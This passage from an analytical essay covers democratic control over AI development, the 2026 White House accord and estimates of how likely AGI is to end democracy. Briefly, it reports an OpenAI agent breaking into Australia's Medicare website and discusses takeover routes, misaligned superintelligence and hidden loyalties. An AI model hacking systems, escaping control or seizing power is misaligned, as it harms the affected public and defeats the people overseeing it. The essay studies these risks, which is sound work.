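Members of the public suggested principles in Anthropic's exercise. The company then merged duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles in a model it released. OpenAI funded similar experiments in 2023, giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. By the same definitions, these grants reached level 1 at most, because OpenAI could ignore whatever the teams produced.

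A high level on the scale does not guarantee democracy. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its members do not represent the public. Moving a bad process up the scale would only make its mistakes binding, so *Democratic AI is Possible* also assesses the quality of a process, including how representative and well informed its participants are and whether outsiders can check what happened.

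The scale also applies to one kind of decision at a time. A company could give the public level-5 control over its chatbot's manners while its executives alone decided whether to build AGI. The companies are at level 0 on that second decision because, as Lovely complains, the whole industry asks people how they would adjust AGI but not whether it should exist.

Lazar and Pascal doubt that an AI company could hand over the larger decision of whether to build AGI, even if it wanted to, because investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will end up setting the agenda. They cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board, whose duty was to the company's mission and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and most of the staff objected, and Altman was back within five days.

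Lazar and Pascal think the only reliably democratic path to AGI would probably include a public laboratory alongside the private ones. This would be very expensive. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. Even the tenfold increase that Lazar and Pascal suggest would come to $26 billion over six years, less than the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in a single round of private funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Public money would also not guarantee public control. Unless the law divided control of a government laboratory, a president could direct it much as an executive directs a company. A public laboratory could also, like a private one, start building AGI without asking voters.

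### Who has authority in late 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a public decision before a company builds AGI. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and similar rules take effect in New York in January 2027. The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to restrict a dangerous general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and it cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas. These laws are all guardrails in Lazar and Pascal's sense.

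The American federal government has mostly left the decision to AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, the accord covers advanced AI in general despite its title, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

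*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees all three. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

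Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Self-reporting has already worked badly. OpenAI learned in August that one of its AI agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide how companies should report such incidents.

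Defenders of the accord could say that the public has already decided, because Americans elected Trump, who opposes strict AI rules, and Congress could ban AGI but has not. They would have a point, since elected representatives who leave an industry alone are also making a choice. But a presidential election combines dozens of issues, neither main candidate in 2024 asked voters for permission to build AGI, and Congress has not voted on the question.

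Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", proposes slowing AI progress in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Then AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the second step "democratic coordination". "Democratic" here refers to the countries where the companies are based, and their citizens would not vote on anything. He does write that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and that a slower pace would allow time for public debate.

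Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that an AI company has broken its promises can report it but cannot fine the company or shut down a training run.

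Amodei told CBS that he wants several elected governments to share oversight because a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company. Lovely also quotes him saying in February that representative governments might contribute to the principles Claude follows, but that he would not involve them yet because legislatures are so slow. Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable. But if his company decides when elected governments are ready to take part, it keeps the power that Lazar and Pascal object to.

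### The superintelligence statement and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people have signed, according to Rost, and the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. The second condition is close to what Lazar and Pascal want, but it applies only to superintelligence, so companies could still build AGI. The statement leaves open who counts as the public and how to measure their support. The signatories, who volunteered, are about one in 60,000 of the world's people.

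Polls of representative samples are better evidence of what people think. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published alongside the statement, 64 per cent said either that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that they should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. In another 2025 poll, by Gallup, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Both polls suggest that the companies are moving faster than most Americans want, but Gallup asked only about rules and did not offer a ban as an option.

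The answers also depend on the wording. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the polling company YouGov asked about the pause in several ways and found between 58 and 61 per cent in favour. The research organisation Rethink Priorities worded the question differently and found 51 per cent in favour.

A pollster can get opposite headlines from the same opinions. Suppose that 30 per cent of people never want superhuman AI, 34 per cent want it only once it is proven safe, and 36 per cent want it as soon as possible. Then 64 per cent say "not yet or never", and 70 per cent say "yes, sooner or later". A legislature would have to choose between these policies, and its members, unlike poll respondents, could propose others, such as allowing AGI only in a public laboratory. Most poll respondents have also never had to defend their view to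 someone who disagrees.

A poll also doesn't bind any company or government, and nobody is accountable if the result turns out badly. On the Democracy Levels scale, a poll could at best inform somebody else's decision. A binding referendum or an act of parliament would meet these objections if it followed a long public debate and a later vote could reverse it. However, the debate would need protection from the influence of chatbots. Hackenburg and Tappin found that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions, and the companies with the most to lose in a referendum on AGI would own the most popular chatbots.

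## How likely democracy is to be lost if AGI arrives

Published estimates of how likely AGI is to lead to the loss of democracy range from "extremely low" to about 80 per cent. They differ partly because some are based on the historical record while others add up the chances of each way it could happen, and partly because they are often about different events.

### Five thousand years of states

States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and dictatorship was the norm until about two centuries ago. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that two centuries are too few to show that democracy will last. Democracy in ancient Greece died out after a few centuries. Witch-hunting in Europe, which killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, took off in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished two centuries later.

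Garfinkel sees "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that a substantially smaller share of people will live under a proper democracy in a thousand years than do today. In a proper democracy, a large part of the population can vote, officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally, and the results at least indirectly decide who leads the state.

The overall risk to democracy is higher than the estimate of four in five, because that estimate assumes that at least a million people still exist and still largely govern themselves. It leaves out extinction and every future in which AI is in charge. If there were a 60 per cent chance of this condition holding, democracy would keep roughly its present share in a fifth of that 60 per cent, or 12 per cent of all futures.

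A reader of the essay objected that Garfinkel gives examples of trends that reversed but no statistics. Even if only 5 per cent of trends reversed after a couple of centuries, a long enough list of trends would include dozens that did. Garfinkel acknowledges that others have lasted far longer. Christianity is still spreading after nearly two thousand years, and Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand. The reader would have kept to an estimate closer to 50 per cent until somebody had chosen the trends systematically. Garfinkel welcomed the criticism and suggested listing every trend that historians think worth mentioning from a few well-documented periods. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which did not. Even then, historians may have overlooked many brief trends.

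Garfinkel also warned that the figure was not "very rigorously thought through". It is best read as a reason not to assume that democracy is permanent, and it is a poor guide to the risk this century. If a lasting decline were equally likely to begin in any year, an 80 per cent chance over a thousand years would mean only about a 15 per cent chance per century.

### The modern record

Data on individual countries are more encouraging, at least for rich ones. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and counted 101 democracies and 40 transitions to dictatorship. Democracies fared worse between the world wars, when dictators and occupying armies took over nearly two-thirds of them in about two decades, according to *Why Democracies Survive*. But the economist Robert Barro found that rising living standards tend to predict a gradual rise in democracy, and that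 democracies that arise without economic development tend not to last.

*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) uses historical data to estimate the risk of the United States losing its democracy and finds it extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that has failed. A later version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023), adds that the share of countries that are democracies remains close to its all-time high. It attributes the recent backsliding mostly to newer democracies with lower incomes and less established institutions.

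Democracy is less common when measured by people instead of countries. 80,000 Hours reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. By these figures, only about a quarter of the world's people live in a democracy that could be lost, though the totals depend heavily on whether India, with more than 1.4 billion people, counts as one.

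Treisman's estimate is a good guide to the risk without AGI. Every democracy in the data needed its people's work, so the data cannot show how much AGI would change that risk, and nearly all the disagreement is about the size of the change. Suppose the historical risk of a breakdown in some rich democracy is 0.05 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent by 2100. The total would rise to about 7 per cent if AGI doubled the annual risk, and to 52 per cent if AGI multiplied it by twenty.

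### Adding up the routes

Another method is to list the ways a small group could take control and estimate the probability of each. The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) did this in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, written for Forethought's newsletter, and put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

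Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk, mainly because nonplus expects the company's government to notice the threat and be strong enough to end it.

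That reason is weaker if the government cannot see what is happening. If hidden loyalties of the kind Cotra describes were so hard to find that the company routes became twice as likely, the total probability would rise to about 31 per cent.

Safeguards are harder to design because democracy could also be lost to a foreign autocracy. A democracy could divide control of its AI perfectly and still be subjugated by a dictator who built superintelligence first. A safeguard that cuts the risk from the country's own leader by two percentage points, but slows its AI enough to raise the risk from abroad by three, would do more harm than good. Checks on who directs an AI system are therefore usually safer than checks that slow research, unless rivals slow down too.

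The estimates for each route combine nonplus's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The estimates have wide ranges, as nonplus stresses. Although the inputs are not evidence, the model makes the reasoning easier to inspect, because a critic can reject one input and see what changes.

### Multiplying it out

The 23 per cent applies only if superintelligence arrives and developers solve alignment. The chance that a small group takes over this century is 23 per cent multiplied by the chance of superintelligence and by the chance that developers solve alignment if it arrives. If these are 50 and 70 per cent, the result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 8 per cent. If the chance of superintelligence is instead 10 per cent, the result is about 1.6 per cent.

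| Chance of superintelligence this century | If alignment has a 30% chance | If alignment has a 70% chance | If alignment has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% | 13% | 17% |

The figures rise from left to right because a group can use superintelligence to rule only if the superintelligence obeys the group. Better alignment makes this danger more likely, but it makes a takeover by the AI itself less likely. The table omits most of what happens when alignment fails, so it doesn't show that alignment research is bad for democracy.

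The 23 per cent figure also omits gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could become effectively irreversible. The threshold of 25 people excludes less extreme outcomes too. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* mentions that automation might concentrate wealth among the owners of capital, and that one country might dominate the world, leaving power with its citizens or rulers. The figure would not include a ruling class of 10,000 shareholders, a dictatorship that entrenched itself in one country while others stayed free, or the collapse of a democracy because of AGI that never became superintelligent.

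A fuller calculation requires a guess for each of these. Only the 23 per cent in the next table comes from nonplus, and the other numbers illustrate how the parts combine. The table uses an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence, which leaves 30 per cent for AGI without superintelligence.

| Future | Chance of this future | Chance that it ends democracy | Contribution |
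|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence: a tiny group takes control | 35% | 23% | 8.1% |
| Aligned superintelligence, no such takeover: gradual disempowerment | 27% (the rest of the 35%) | 10% | 2.7% |
| Superintelligence that nobody has aligned | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| AGI without superintelligence | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |

The contributions add up to about 21 per cent. All of these futures require AGI, which has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, so the chance that democracy is lost if AGI arrives is 21 divided by 80, or about 27 per cent. Someone who gave AGI only a 20 per cent chance, but agreed about how likely each outcome would be once it arrived, would put the overall risk at about 5 per cent and the conditional risk still at about 27 per cent. A person can therefore think democracy is unlikely to be lost and still think that building AGI would be very dangerous for it.

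### Optimists and pessimists

David Duvenaud is among the most pessimistic. He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. One of his reasons is that owning things may not protect people. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud fears that humanity could similarly end up nominally owning a machine economy that it neither runs nor understands.

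The comparison is better evidence for a loss of influence than for doom. Duvenaud himself says the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer, and he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the wealth forever. His figure also covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then either fail at alignment or face a faster takeover.

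The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than most, thinks alignment will probably fail. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states the institute's view that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction. On this view, nonplus's condition almost never holds. If alignment had only a 5 per cent chance, takeover by a tiny group would contribute about 0.6 per cent instead of 8, and democracy would most likely end through human extinction.

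Another essay, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where the danger lies. It gives a more than 50 per cent chance that the world is heading by default towards stable autocracy. Its simulation suggests that society's time to intervene runs out around 2027, as AI replaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. The essay says it expects to be wrong in specific ways. The 2027 date depends on how quickly people lose their jobs, and it looks too early because there has been no large effect on employment so far.

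Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. If they are right, the threat from autocracies is smaller than many people fear. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains what autocrats hope to gain from AI. Capable subordinates are best placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, and their states are badly governed as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help dictators escape this trade-off between loyalty and competence by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them, though Gunitsky's title suggests that it won't be easy. An autocracy that did escape it would lose one of its main disadvantages in competing with democracies.

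| Who | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman | American democracy breaks down | "Extremely low" | Historical patterns continue |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | About 23% | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy is the default outcome | Over 50% | Present course continues |
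| Duvenaud, in Wiblin | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% | None stated |
| Garfinkel | A substantially smaller share of people live in proper democracies in a thousand years | About 80% | At least a million people exist and largely govern themselves |

Hardly any of these estimates contradict one another. Treisman could be right about the United States without AGI, nonplus about aligned superintelligence, and Garfinkel about the year 3000. The clearest conflict is between Duvenaud and people who expect AI to remain a normal technology, because his estimate covers this century and has no stated conditions.

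### Where the figures could mislead

The probabilities of different routes can be added only if no future is counted under more than one. Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' overview of power concentration, reports in *New 80k problem profile* a complaint that most takeovers will involve both people and AI seeking power. Suppose a president seizes power with military AI, and ten years later the AI stops obeying. One forecaster might record this as a coup and another as misaligned AI, and anyone who added their estimates would count it twice. Hadshar also described to 80,000 Hours how a handful of people could slowly come to control the important political decisions, partly by shaping what everyone else reads and believes. That future belongs under gradual disempowerment but could also meet the 25-person threshold. The larger table above avoids this overlap by applying the rate for gradual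 disempowerment only to futures in which no tiny group has taken control.

The steps also depend on one another. Suppose a fast intelligence explosion and slow progress are equally likely. In the fast case, superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If it is aligned, a tiny group has a 40 per cent chance of taking over. In the slow case the figures are 10, 90 and 6 per cent. The averages are still 50, 70 and 23 per cent, but the chance of a takeover rises from 8 to about 9 per cent, and the chance of an unaligned superintelligence rises from 15 to 23 per cent. Speed makes takeover easier and alignment harder, and these effects nearly cancel out for the takeover but not for misalignment. Using averages would therefore hide much of the danger of a fast explosion.

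How a forecaster divides up the problem can also change the answer. Breaking a coup into a long chain of necessary steps tends to give a low number. If six things must go right for the plotters and each has a 70 per cent chance, the result is 12 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the result is 53 per cent, and few people can tell by intuition whether a step should get 70 or 90. The estimate tends to be high when the forecaster lists many separate routes, because even a far-fetched route seems to deserve 2 or 3 per cent, and twenty of them add up to about half. Psychologists have found that people usually give a higher total when they judge specific causes one at a time than when they judge the whole category together.

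Figures given in conversation can be even less stable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10 per cent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In a 2024 question-and-answer session, Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. He may have had different periods or conditions in mind, but both figures are only remarks, which are a weak basis for government planning.

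Forecasters can normally improve by checking their predictions against what happened, but no society has yet gone through the arrival of AGI, so they have had no such feedback here. Page describes a good and a bad future for democracy under AI without giving either a probability, which is a respectable choice. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and spending nothing amounts to assuming the risk is negligible. The forecasters' figures are good enough to reject that assumption, but not to show whether the risk is closer to 5 or 30 per cent.

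### What a low probability justifies

Governments already spend money to prevent disasters that probably won't happen. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Netherlands decided to protect its most populous stretch of coast against a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years. The chance of such a surge in any 74-year period is about 0.7 per cent. The takeover route contributes more than twice that, 1.6 per cent, even if superintelligence has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving. However, Dutch engineers could extrapolate from decades of tide measurements, while the 1.6 per cent is based on intuition.

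Carvalho argues that an extreme political outcome from AI is worth considering, "however unlikely", because AI has features that earlier waves of automation lacked. It can replace cognitive work in general, and a few companies could supply it to the whole world. People also tend to avoid thinking about the threat. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Carvalho, 62 per cent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected a major impact on their own job.

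Critics can reply that this reasoning has no natural limit. Philosophers illustrate this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in exchange. If the man thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance the stranger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average, so he apparently ought to do it. A government that reasoned this way would let whoever made the most extravagant claims set its budget. Arguments about AI are open to this objection when they multiply a small probability by millions of years of entrenched tyranny, because even a one-in-a-billion risk would then outweigh the benefits of every school and hospital.

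Precautions can be justified without assuming such enormous stakes. Suppose citizens would give up a fifth of national income rather than lose self-government, and a set of safeguards would cut the risk by an eighth. If the risk is 8 per cent, the safeguards reduce it by one percentage point and are worth 0.2 per cent of national income, or $60 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. They are worth $12 billion if the risk is 1.6 per cent, but only $750,000 if it is one in a million, so a tiny speculative risk doesn't dominate the budget. The calculation ignores when the loss would occur and how later generations would value democracy, but it shows that a risk of a few per cent is enough to justify serious spending.

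The loss of democracy could be irreversible, which is another reason to act early. A later parliament can abolish audits of military AI if they prove unnecessary, but if they were necessary and never required, there may be no later parliament with the power to introduce them. This favours precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if AGI never comes. The measures that *AI-enabled coups* proposes mostly meet these criteria: rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical means of enforcing them, and access to AI for several institutions that can check one another.

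The same argument counts against some precautions. Emergency powers are meant to be temporary, but a government can keep renewing them, as El Salvador's has. A worldwide surveillance system built to prevent a takeover could be used to carry one out. A long ban on AGI is easier to reverse, but it would delay any medicines AGI might discover, and some people would die waiting for them. A 2 per cent risk to democracy would probably not justify such a ban on its own, but a 20 per cent risk might, particularly if much of it came from misaligned AI that could kill people as well as rule them.

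### Harms that are already here

Money and attention devoted to a possible takeover are not available for other problems. In *Big AI to humanity*, Matthew Butterick (2026) complains that public discussion of AI still centers on science-fiction scenarios, which he says are mostly a "vessel for fear" and do not suggest realistic policy changes. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so he has a stake in which harms get attention. He does not dismiss catastrophe, but has argued since 2024 that it is much more likely to come from failed alignment than from a malevolent machine.

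Carvalho thinks fears of killer robots have overshadowed the danger from the people who control AI, and *AI-enabled coups* describes coups as about as important as a takeover by AI but much more neglected. Both could be right, since legislators have little time for any of these subjects, but advocates have an incentive to call their own cause neglected.

Present harms have a strong claim to attention because there is no doubt that they occur. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and police forces are now using facial recognition against protesters. A politician who told those parents that a 2 per cent risk of dictatorship mattered more would be asking them to accept a definite harm for an uncertain benefit to others.

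The remedies for AI's present harms and for the risks of AGI overlap a good deal. An inspector with the power to examine a benefits algorithm could later examine a military AI system, and limits on police surveillance protect protesters both now and in the future. Work on present harms also provides feedback that forecasts of AGI lack, because a legislature can see within a year or two whether its inspectors got the data they asked for.

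The conflict between protecting people from today's AI and preparing for superintelligence is greater when a safeguard only matters if AI becomes far more capable, such as research on detecting hidden loyalties in superhuman systems. A government could fund that research without taking much from the victims of today's systems, because the work needs a few specialists rather than a large share of the budget. Parliamentary time is harder to divide. If a session has room for only one AI bill, a bill that gives citizens a right to challenge automated decisions and inspectors access to every system the state uses would do more for both aims than one written only for superintelligence.
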